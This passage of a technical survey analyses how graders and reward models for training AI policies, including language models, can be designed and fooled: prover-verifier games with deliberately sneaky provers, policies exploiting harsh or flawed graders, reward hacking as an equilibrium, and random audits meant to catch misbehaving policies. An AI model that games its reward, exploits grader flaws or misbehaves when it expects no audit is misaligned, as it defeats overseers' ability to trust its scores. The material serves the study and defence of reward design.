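If the maze is impossible, both navigators fail and the adversary gets no reward, so it has to find mazes that one can solve and the other can't. When faster solutions get more reward, easy mazes of this kind give the adversary the most reward, so the difficulty rises gradually as the navigator in training improves. On two hand-designed mazes, called Labyrinth and Maze, navigators trained this way succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for those trained against the purely hostile adversary.

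The repaired game is still zero-sum. Dennis and colleagues treat the adversary and the second navigator as a single player opposed to the navigator in training. They prove that if those two jointly play a best response, the navigator in training minimises its worst-case regret at equilibrium. The improvement came from changing the payoff, which now depends on what is achievable in each maze.

The same payoff doesn't work directly for a grader, because a grader controls the reward itself, while a maze builder controls only the walls and can't change the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the grader's payoff is the score of a second policy's response minus the score of the first policy's, and the second policy is free to cooperate with the grader. The second policy can then give whichever response the first gives least often, and the grader can score that response 1 and everything else 0.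 The first policy's best defence is again to choose evenly among S, P and H, regardless of the gold reward. The comparison helps only if the second policy is known to behave well, which is why some zero-sum proposals compare the policy with an expert.

Language-model training has similar difficulties. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model both wrote instructions and answered them, and the instruction writer received the negative of the answerer's reward. In some experiments the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, for example, the answerer learned to reply to most instructions in Python code. Adding a quality score to both players' rewards prevented this and made the game general-sum. The overall difference in the reported comparison was small, however, with the zero-sum version beating the original model in 40.1% of comparisons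 and the revised version in 40.6%.

Other systems withhold rewards for impossible tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common rule that rewards a task writer more for harder tasks, but only if some attempts succeed and some fail. *ACE* (2026), which trains a model to write tests for programs, discards any test that every candidate program fails, because such tests tend to contain invalid inputs. These filters take little compute, but they also remove valid tasks that are too hard for the current policy.

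Checking the tests against a correct solution avoids that problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues run each generated test on a program known to be correct, discard the tests that cause errors and fix any wrong expected answers. Half of the test writer's reward is for valid tests and half is for difficulty. Their coding models did as well as or better than models trained on human-written tests. This makes an adversarial test writer useful, but only for problems with a known solution.

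### Harsh graders and a right of appeal

A grader rewarded for every fault it finds has an incentive to fail good work on trivial grounds. In a mild case, the policy learns to write defensively, perhaps by filling a short program with unnecessary checks. In a severe case, the grader interprets an ambiguous instruction in a strained way that no reasonable answer could satisfy. Honest work then gets no reward, and the policy can score only by exploiting the grader.

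One proposed safeguard lets the policy appeal. The policy could challenge the task or the verdict, but it would have to supply checkable evidence, such as proof that a required file is missing, or ask a precise question whose answer would resolve an ambiguity. A separate judge would rule on the appeal and pass difficult cases to more capable judges, and finally to a human. Alternatively, the burden of proof could fall on the grader, which would have to justify each test as a fair reading of the instructions.

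To discourage frivolous appeals, the policy would also output the probability that its appeal will succeed and receive a penalty equal to the squared error. If the appeal fails, the penalty is 0.81 for an estimate of 90% and 0.01 for an estimate of 10%. A policy could avoid the penalty by never appealing, so developers would need to request a probability at random moments and include some tasks they know are impossible.

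The appeal judge can't have the same payoff as the grader, or it would reject every appeal. It needs an independent basis for deciding which responses deserved a better score, such as a reference answer, a file it can inspect or a human ruling.

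## A grader paid for accuracy on known labels

A known correct answer is the simplest independent basis for a verdict. A grader whose payoff depends on matching that answer gains nothing by rejecting good work or approving bad work. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds a two-player game around this payoff. The policy, called the prover, sees a yes-or-no question and sends a message about it. The grader, called the verifier, reads both and outputs a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's payoff rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer, while the prover's payoff rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not yes is correct.

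The game borrows from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory that studies how a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The verifier can't answer a question alone, but it may be able to check the prover's argument. In one task from Anil and colleagues, a 10×10 image contains a single plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to know where to look.

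### Shared and opposed interests

Let v be the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Each player minimises a loss:

verifier's loss = −log v if the answer is yes, and −log(1 − v) if it is no

prover's loss = −log v in both cases

When the answer is yes, the prover and verifier have the same loss. With logarithms to base 2, raising v from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it from 1 to 0.15. When the answer is no, the same change cuts the prover's loss to 0.15 but raises the verifier's from 1 to 3.32. The players' interests therefore coincide when the answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the game is neither zero-sum nor common-payoff. After training on the plus-sign task, the prover pointed to the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise to the patch that looked most like one.

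To handle both cases, a verifier must be complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it of a correct yes, and sound if no prover can ever convince it of a wrong yes. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier could be complete by always outputting yes, or sound by always outputting no.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

A strategy in this game is a rule covering every possible question, and training fixes that rule by setting a network's weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the players could choose their rules and learn which question they face. For each order, they asked whether reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol.

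| Order of events | Is equilibrium enough? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | – |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | – |
| Both players at once, question | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, both players at once | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
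| Question, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |

Only the first two orders work, and in both the verifier commits before the prover does and before anyone sees the question.

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its rule after seeing the question. It can then choose "always say yes" if the answer is yes and "always say no" otherwise, which gives it zero loss without reading a message. A grader that memorises the label of every training response has the same defect, because it is perfectly accurate on those responses but hasn't learned to check anything.

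Flood-the-zone occurs when the prover commits first and the verifier responds before seeing the question. Suppose half the answers are yes, and the prover can either send the true answer or always send the same blank message. If it sends the truth, the verifier answers every question correctly, and the prover's loss on the "no" questions is infinite because v, the verifier's probability of yes, is 0. If it sends the blank, the verifier's best response is v = 0.5, and the prover's loss is 1 on every question, so the prover sends the blank. More generally, a verifier that responds optimally gives yes an average probability of one half, whatever the messages are. Informative messages only spread v around that average, and a logarithmic loss penalises the low values more than it rewards the high ones.

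When both players choose at once, every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium. The verifier's loss is already zero, and the prover can't gain because it already wins every "yes" question and can't win a "no" question. But the game also has equilibria in which the prover sends useless messages and the verifier ignores them. The verifier has no reason to read useless messages, and the prover has no reason to send useful ones that will be ignored. This is the coordination problem, and neither player can fix it alone.

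A verifier that commits first avoids this, provided that at least one of the rules it can choose is complete and sound. If it commits to such a rule, the prover's best response is to send valid proofs where they exist, and the verifier's loss is zero. Under any other rule, the prover's response leaves the verifier with a positive loss on at least one question. A verifier that anticipates the response will therefore choose a complete and sound rule.

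Working out how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of compute, so Anil and colleagues trained the two in alternation, as if they moved simultaneously. They proved that this works in a toy problem where the prover can't fake the message that signals a yes, provided the verifier learns faster than the prover. If the prover's updates instead take account of the verifier's response, the direction of learning reverses and the prover ends up sending only uninformative messages.

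To test whether training had reached a good equilibrium in the plus-sign task, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also optimised messages directly to maximise the chance of a yes. On a 0-to-1 measure of resistance to false claims, the verifier scored 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. A verifier trained beside a prover that always argued for the correct answer scored 0 against both. Although these results come from the best of four training runs on a very small task, the first verifier passed the reuse test described earlier.

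### Average errors and worst cases

The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, and Anil and colleagues also restricted which strategies the players could use. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that without those restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium need not be valid, and a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. They count a protocol as valid if the chance of rejecting a correct yes plus the chance of accepting a false one, each measured on the worst question, is less than 1.

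A verifier can have a low average loss but a high worst-case loss. Suppose a prover can always fool one verifier on a particular 1% of questions, while another verifier errs 30% of the time on every question. The first has a much lower average error, but it isn't valid because it always fails on some questions. The second is valid, and taking a majority vote over many runs would make its errors rare. Minimising average loss would still select the first.

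Their remedy replaces the averages with worst cases. Let W_yes be the verifier's error rate on the worst question whose answer is yes, and W_no the same for questions whose answer is no. Then

verifier's loss = W_yes + W_no

prover's loss = W_yes − W_no

The players share the first term and oppose each other on the second, as in the original game. With these losses, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. But the theorem requires more of the designer, because a random sample of labelled questions may not include the worst one.

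Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on a task where the verifier, GPT-4o mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Some programs had a subtle bug inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. With GPT-4o as the prover and several rounds of messages, the trained verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. They then changed the training so that the true label sometimes replaced the verifier's guess. This greatly improved the verifier trained alone, so part of the original advantage probably came from the training method rather than the prover.

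### Provers that write solutions

A language model usually has to produce an answer, not only argue that the answer is yes. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to grade-school math problems with known answers. The prover writes a full solution, and the verifier gives a score estimating whether the final answer is correct. One language model plays the prover in both a helpful and a sneaky role. In the helpful role, any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one, and among correct solutions the reward rises with the verifier's score. The sneaky role uses the same rule with correct and incorrect swapped.

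Kirchner and colleagues proved that a verifier-first equilibrium of this game is equivalent to completeness and soundness, if the prover can use any deterministic strategy. The sneaky role ensures soundness because, at equilibrium, the sneaky prover submits whichever incorrect solution scores highest. If the verifier gives that solution 0, it must give every incorrect solution 0.

They alternated between fitting a new verifier to labelled solutions from all earlier rounds and training the prover against it. The verifiers became harder to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. People with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the rounds went on. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and one a ten-thousandth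 of the prover's size made training unstable.

The theorem was only a loose guide to which rewards worked. Training went poorly with a reward that closely followed its assumptions, possibly because the helpful and sneaky roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The most successful reward broke the assumptions by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not it was correct.

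The game also made the prover less accurate. It reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax, because the more accurate prover's solutions became hard to follow and eventually unintelligible. With any accuracy payoff, the labels that train the verifier could instead train the policy directly, and here that produced more correct answers. The game adds solutions that people can check and a verifier that might work on problems without labels. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the verifier works on other kinds of problem.

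In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. They first train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze it. They then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee prove that in the verifier-first equilibria of this game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

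On a set of grade-school problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. The prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Their equilibrium also guarantees less about the policy. If the solver is wrong, the translator faithfully presents the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. The grader never scores a response too highly, but the policy can still fail to find a better one.

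### What the adversary contributes

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, measured the effect of leaving the adversary out of the verifier's training. They trained image classifiers with two provers. A frozen model first scores how well each image matches 10,000 short phrases, such as "rodeo" or "cardboard". The helpful prover picks 32 phrases to help the verifier name the image's class, and the adversarial prover picks 32 to mislead it. The verifier sees only the chosen phrases and may decline to answer.

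This arrangement gives the shared and opposed interests to separate players. The helpful prover minimises the verifier's loss on the phrases it picks, and the adversarial prover maximises the loss on its own selection. The verifier minimises

(1 − γ) · loss with the helpful prover + γ · loss with the adversarial prover

Turan and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 0.5. They measured completeness as the share of images the verifier classified correctly with the helpful prover, and soundness as the share it either classified correctly or declined to classify with the adversarial prover. At γ = 0, soundness was 37.9% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and 10.4% on ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes of larger ones). Completeness stayed high, so an evaluation with the helpful prover alone would not have revealed the problem. At every positive γ they tried, completeness barely changed and soundness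 rose close to the levels in their main experiments, which were above 99.9% on both datasets.

These figures describe resistance to one trained adversary, and a different search might find phrases that fool the verifier more often. A verifier can also easily achieve high soundness by declining to answer. A version that selected pixels instead of phrases had a soundness of 96.3% on CIFAR-100 but a completeness of only 15.3%.

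An adversary can also be weak because its objective is wrong. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues this for a related problem, in which an attacker slightly changes an image's pixels to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually describe this as a zero-sum game over the classification error. But an image is either misclassified or not, so the error changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training. In practice both players optimize a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

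With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so it is an upper bound on the error. A defender can therefore limit the error by minimising cross-entropy, but an attacker that maximises it may cause no error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero. Suppose one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.28 and each of nine other classes 0.08. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy is 1.84. Another change gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The classifier is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 1.15. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and fails, although the second would have succeeded.

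Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, while the attacker maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the correct one. That margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained in the usual way peaked at 46.7% accuracy under a standard attack, then fell to 39.9% by the end of training. With the separate objectives, accuracy peaked slightly lower, at 45.7%, but barely declined, ending at 45.4%.

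The ideal game in their argument is still zero-sum. They object to keeping the payoffs opposed after replacing the true error with a substitute, because a substitute that one player can safely minimise may be useless for the other to maximise. The same concern applies to Turan and colleagues, whose adversary maximises a modified cross-entropy, so their soundness figures may be somewhat too high. It also applies to any adversary that searches for a grader's mistakes using a substitute for the gold reward.

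### Accuracy by steering

In the games above, the verifier has little influence over which labels it has to predict. Whether a plus sign is blue doesn't depend on anything the players do, and the sneaky prover's reward ensures a supply of incorrect solutions. In ordinary reinforcement learning from a learned reward, however, the labels depend on the policy's responses, and the policy chooses those responses based on the grader's scores. A grader rewarded for its accuracy on those responses can therefore influence which labels it has to predict.

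Take the three-response example and pay the grader

−Σ p(y) · (r(y) − g(y))²

where p, r and g are the policy's probabilities, the scores and the gold rewards, as before. When the players move at once, this game has the good and bad equilibria set out earlier. Letting the grader commit first doesn't remove the bad ones. It can still lead the policy to P with no error, or to H if negative scores are allowed (0 for H and −0.1 for the others), and perfect scores would earn it no more.

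If S is slightly hard to judge, the grader is no longer indifferent and does better when the policy gives the worse response, P. Suppose the sound response is worth 0.9 on half of all prompts and 0.7 on the other half, and the grader can't distinguish the two halves. Its best score for S is the average, 0.8, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.01. The partial response is always worth 0.5, so the grader can score it perfectly. A grader that commits first will therefore steer the policy to P.

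A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this, although it gives every response some probability, so every wrong score lowers the grader's payoff. The table compares accurate scores with steering scores, first without a penalty and then with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each response with equal probability.

| Scores for S, P, H | KL penalty | Policy's main response | Grader's mean squared error | Average gold reward |
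|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0 | None | S (100%) | 0.0100 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | None | P (100%) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0 | β = 0.1 | S (95%) | 0.0095 | 0.79 |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | β = 0.1 | P (99%) | 0.0043 | 0.50 |

If the grader scores the best response at 0, the policy gives that response less than 1% of the time, which cuts the grader's error under the penalty by more than half. If the grader could judge S perfectly, the penalty would solve the problem, because only correct scores for all three responses would give zero error.

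Moving first helps the verifier find a good rule in a prover-verifier game, but letting the grader move first does harm here. When the players move at the same time and the policy gives S, 0.8 is the best available score for S, so the grader can't gain by changing its scores. The good outcome is therefore an equilibrium. A grader that moves first can abandon that outcome, because its choice of scores changes what the policy does next.

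Ordinary refitting treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it doesn't optimize the grader to steer the policy. Developers could still get the same result if they trained a separate policy on each of several candidate graders and kept the grader that was most accurate on its own policy's outputs. They would then choose the second row of the table over the first. Anil and colleagues warn, for a different reason, that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success. The verifier may be relying on a telltale feature of the prover's messages instead of checking the proof.

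The grader gains nothing by steering the policy if every response always has equal weight in the grader's payoff, because the policy's choices then don't affect the grader's error. But this requires a label for every response, and nobody can label all of a language model's possible outputs one by one.

A balanced sample is a compromise that takes fewer resources, and Kirchner and colleagues used one in a variant where the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. They trained each prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then trained the next verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, including solutions from throughout the prover's training. Provers generally took longer to exploit the verifier in later rounds, but the verifiers did not always become more robust to other attacks.

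In the three-response example, suppose S always makes up half of the grader's labelled sample. Lowering S's score from 0.8 to 0 raises the error on that half from 0.01 to 0.65, whatever the policy does, so the grader no longer benefits from steering the policy to P. But this requires a source of S and a way to recognise it as correct, even when the policy never produces it. In grade-school mathematics, earlier versions of the prover supply correct solutions and an answer key identifies them. A counsellor's reply has no answer key, so people would have to label the missing responses or a method would have to infer their labels.

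## A grader paid for the behaviour it produces

Designers want accurate scores mainly because accurate scores should lead to good behaviour. The third aim rewards the grader for the behaviour itself. The grader, or the designer who chooses it, commits to a set of scores, the policy trains on them, and the grader then receives the average gold reward of the policy's responses. This puts one optimisation inside another:

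choose r to maximise Σ p_r(y) g(y),

where p_r is the p that maximises Σ p(y) r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, can't choose an agent's actions directly, so it offers a contract that pays for results and anticipates how the agent will respond. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the designer is the principal, the policy is the agent, the grader is the contract, and the KL penalty acts as the agent's cost. Unlike an employer, who pays wages out of profits, the designer loses nothing by giving high scores, so nothing in the designer's payoff discourages extreme scores.

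### Useful scores need not be accurate

A grader that scores S, P and H at 1, 0 and 0 is wrong about S by 0.2 and about P by 0.5. But without a KL penalty the policy always gives S, so the grader gets a reward of 0.8, the maximum possible. Any other scores that rank S highest would get the same reward.

This result requires the grader to commit first. If both players move at the same time, the grader takes the policy's behaviour as given, so changing the scores doesn't affect the grader's payoff. The flawed grader and a policy that always gives H then form a Nash equilibrium.

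The blank grader leaves the policy indifferent between responses, so the grader's payoff also depends on how the policy breaks ties. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a weak one, which assumes the opposite. The blank grader is optimal under the strong assumption but gets no payoff under the weak one. A designer should therefore make the grader score S clearly above the alternatives.

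Even then, the scores may fail the reuse test, because this payoff doesn't stop the designer from scoring H above P.

A KL penalty makes the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. The table assumes β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each option equal probability.

| Scores for S, P, H | Probability of S | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (blank) | 33% | 0.43 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0 (accurate) | 46% | 0.53 |
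| 1, 0.625, 0 (accurate scores, stretched) | 49% | 0.56 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 58% | 0.57 |

The inaccurate scores do best because exaggeration partly offsets the penalty, which holds the policy back. About two-thirds of the improvement over accurate scores comes from using the full range from 0 to 1, and the rest comes from underrating P.

### The best scores under a KL penalty

*Reward Shaping* works out the best scores when each must lie between 0 and a bound B. If J is the policy's current average gold reward, a small increase in the score of response y changes J at the rate

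p(y) · (g(y) − J) / β

Raising a score therefore helps exactly when the response is better than the policy's average. The designer should raise the scores of above-average responses to B and lower all the others to 0. These changes shift the average, so the right cutoff is the average gold reward of the resulting policy. The paper proves that each prompt has only one such cutoff, and estimates it from a sample of the reference policy's responses.

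In the table, the cutoff is 0.57, so only S gets the full point. But giving the full point to the best response alone can be a mistake if the reference policy rarely produces it. If the reference policy produces S 5% of the time, P 45% and H 50%, scores of 1, 0 and 0 give an average gold reward of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.34 from accurate scores. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.39.

In the paper's introductory example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2 respectively. Accurate scores raise the neutral share to 23%, while scores of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. With only two responses, using 0 and 3 has the same effect as keeping the accurate scores and cutting β to a third of its value. The method differs from weakening the penalty only when there are more than two responses or more than one prompt, because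 the cutoff then depends on the prompt.

The bound B limits how far the policy can move. For the methods in the paper, the KL divergence from the reference is at most T · B / β, where T is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) in a response. Without a bound, the designer would give S an infinite score. The paper adds the bound to prevent reward hacking, but reward hacking can't occur in its model, which treats a grader fitted to preferences as the user's true utility.

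The experiments used the shaped scores to steer frozen language models as they generated text, with two existing steering methods, and did not retrain the policy. Across six comparisons on two sets of user prompts, shaping raised the average score by 0.10 to 0.32 over the same method without it. For example, one eight-billion-parameter model scored 2.95 unsteered, 3.10 with ordinary steering and 3.37 with shaping. The grader that guided the steering also supplied these scores, so the gains could still reflect hacking.

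GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated the shaped response at least as good as the ordinary steered one in 67% of comparisons on average. Two equally good methods would also exceed 50% on this measure, because ties count in favour of shaping. When the researchers scored the responses with a different grader from the one that guided them, shaping still scored higher in all three tests, though in one the gain was only from −4.58 to −4.52. The two graders in that test agreed on the best of ten responses for only 20% of prompts, so at least one often failed to match the user's true utility, if a single true utility exists.

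The evidence for the bound is better. With ordinary unbounded steering, putting more weight on the grader kept raising its scores, but GPT-4's ratings fell until the steered response matched or beat the unsteered one in fewer than 40% of comparisons. A tight cap on each token's score prevented this decline.

Shaping can't correct the grader it starts from. If the designer mistakes the flawed grader's scores for gold rewards, the same rule gives S and H a full point each. With the even reference and β = 1, the average gold reward is then about 0.42, slightly worse than leaving the policy alone.

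### Qualities the score leaves out

Economists have long studied contracts that can measure only part of the work. The main example in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers may neglect the latter. If the measured activity is measured without error and the other not at all, the best rate of pay for the measured activity is

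B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of the measured and unmeasured activities. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one activity rises with more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured activity's marginal cost rises as more of it is done. If both activities have a marginal value of 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4. If the activities support each other, the ratio is negative, and at −0.6 the best rate is 1.6.

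Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract for a building contractor whose work is worthless without some unmeasured care, provided the contractor will do some work without extra pay. The equivalent for a language model is to give every response the same score, which leaves the policy at its reference. At β = 1, a designer should prefer this to the flawed grader, since training on the flawed grader makes the policy slightly worse.

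Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI and conclude that hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They start from five axioms:

- The quality of a response has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
- The policy's effort responds to the evaluation.
- Its total effort is limited.
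- Each tool the policy can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools.

They also assume that the policy acts as if it gave dimension i the weight

λ · r_i + (1 − λ) · w_i if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ) · w_i if not

Here w_i is the dimension's true importance, r_i is its positive weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to aims the policy has absorbed from its designers. The uncovered dimensions always get the lowest weight relative to their true importance. Because total effort is fixed, the policy puts too little into them, and overall quality falls below the best attainable.

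Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each is the square root of effort, λ = 0.5, and the reward weight is 1. An even split of effort would be best, but the policy puts 80% into the covered dimension, which leaves overall quality 5% below the best attainable. Under the axioms some loss is certain, but it need not be large. Because the loss is measured against that best attainable quality, training may still have improved the policy.

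In a simple experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning. As training raised the reward from the verifier, the share of fully correct answers fell.

Several premises are open to question. The equilibrium is only the policy's best response to a fixed evaluation, and the designer never chooses the reward weights. In the numerical example, lowering the reward weight towards zero brings the split of effort back towards even. A weight of zero is Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, which the theorem excludes only by requiring every r_i to be positive. Wang and Huang also treat the dimensions as competing for effort, though they acknowledge that the distortion shrinks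 when work on a covered dimension improves an uncovered one.

Their reply to the idea of one grader that judges the whole response is less convincing. They argue that a single score counts as one dimension of evaluation, however complex the grader. But whether a policy neglects a quality depends on whether that quality affects the score, not on how many numbers the grader outputs. The gold reward is also a single number, and a policy trained on it would have no reason to neglect anything.

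Wang and Huang also use the fifth axiom to argue that hacking gets worse without limit as policies gain tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would fall from 91% coverage to 10%. They infer that the distortion must grow, but their main theorem doesn't establish this. If the numerical example is extended to many dimensions, the loss peaks at 6% when the evaluation covers a third of them. It drops to 0.5% when the evaluation covers one in a hundred, because the evaluation then diverts little of the total effort. The loss could still grow if the few covered dimensions carried very large rewards.

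### Measuring behaviour with audits

Basing a grader's payoff on the behaviour it produces assumes that someone can measure the gold reward of the resulting policy. The payoff is an average, so a random sample of responses is enough to estimate it. A designer would need to audit about 730 responses from each policy to tell the one trained on accurate scores (0.53) from the one trained on scores of 1, 0 and 0 (0.57), with a difference of twice the standard error. That number doesn't depend on how many responses the policies produce in total. But the designer must also train a policy for each candidate grader, which may take more resources than the audits.

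In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a search that needed less compute. One language model wrote a program or abstained, and a second model could try to write a test that exposed a bug. A controller chose among eight tables of rewards for the two models. It trained both on the chosen table for a while, measured the results on fresh problems, and used them to choose the next table. The designer's payoff was highest for a correct program that the second model left alone, slightly positive for abstaining, and lowest for an undetected error.

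Over 80 rounds, the share of the first model's responses that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, counting abstentions as responses. Under two fixed reward tables, the share stayed near 60%. Each method had only one training run. On a separate benchmark, the trained model submitted wrong programs for 57% of problems, compared with 84% for a model trained on a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems, and it did worse than the untrained model on the designer's own payoff. The rewards chosen from the measurements suited the original problems. The experiment also relied on programs that tests could check, which made the designer's payoff unusually easy to measure.

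Audits can also correct the policy's reward during training. Suppose a weak check gives H a score of 1, a strong check would give it 0, and one response in ten is chosen at random for the strong check. If H gets 1 when unaudited and −9 when audited, its average reward is 0, the same as if every response had been given the strong check. However, individual rewards are noisier because each is now either 1 or −9, and the gap grows as audits become rarer.

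*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) finds that it helps to start by auditing prompts where few responses pass, because a hack gets the biggest boost there. When an update compares sixteen responses to the same prompt, a lone pass scores 0.94 above the group's average, while each of eight passes scores only 0.5 above it. In a programming task, auditing in this order suppressed hacking with half the labels.

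The paper also recommends a deliberately inaccurate reward of −1 for hacks when every pass in a group is a hack. Correcting their rewards from 1 to 0 would give every response in the group the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing. Using −1 reverses the original update and pushes the policy away from the hack.

If another model decides when to audit, its incentives matter too. Suppose that, in a game Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the policy gains 0.3 by misbehaving and loses 1 if caught. The auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.2 for a false alarm. At equilibrium, it audits 30% of the time and the policy behaves well 75% of the time. Doubling the policy's penalty for being caught halves the auditing and leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged, because the auditor has less reason to audit. If developers instead commit to auditing 40% of responses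 at random, the policy's expected loss from misbehaving is 0.4, which exceeds the 0.3 it gains, so it does better to behave.

Random audits can still miss rare failures. If a policy produces H once in a thousand responses, 400 audits have a 67% chance of finding no example. Audits also measure only the judge's verdicts, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and more of them won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. If H fools the judge as well, auditing every response would still favour the grader that produces H.

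## A grader trained on attacks with inferred labels

Labelling by hand is slow, and the policy hasn't yet produced some of the responses that most need labels. Several systems therefore train an attacker, a model that searches for responses the grader overrates, and then retrain the grader on what the attacker finds. They use a rule to label which of these responses are errors, instead of having people judge each one. The rule is based on a second grader's scores, the grader's internal representations, or a comparison with a trusted text.

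The rule replaces the gold reward in the players' payoffs, which limits what an equilibrium can guarantee. At best, the grader gives a low score to every response that the attacker can produce and that the rule marks as an error. It may still overrate bad responses that the rule misses or that the attacker can't produce. If the rule marks a good response as an error, the grader learns to underrate it.

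### Disagreement between graders

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, treat strong disagreement between two graders as the sign of an error. Their system, Adv-RM, attacks a target grader r₁ and compares its scores with those of another grader, r₂. The attacker is a language model with the payoff

r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y), provided that r₁(y) > T

T is the average score that r₁ gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. A response that r₁ scores below T always earns the attacker less than one that r₁ scores above T. With λ between 8 and 12, the attacker looks mainly for responses that r₂ scores very low and r₁ still scores above T.

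A response counts as an error if it passes the threshold and its value of r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. It enters the grader's training data as the loser of a pair, with an above-average response from the starting model as the winner. The grader's payoff is still the log-probability it gives to the recorded preferences, which now include about 1,000 of these pairs. The players' interests conflict on the new pairs, but the grader also gains from accuracy on the original human comparisons, where the attacker has nothing at stake, so the game as a whole is general-sum.

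In the three-response example, let r₁ be the flawed grader and let r₂ score S, P and H at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The starting model is the earlier baseline, which gives S 50% of the time, P 49% and H 1%, so T is about 0.65. With λ = 8, the attacker earns −5.6 for S and 0.1 for H, while P falls below the threshold, so it produces H, which is 4.0 standard deviations above average on the disagreement measure. Retraining on a pair in which S beats H then lowers H's score relative to S's.

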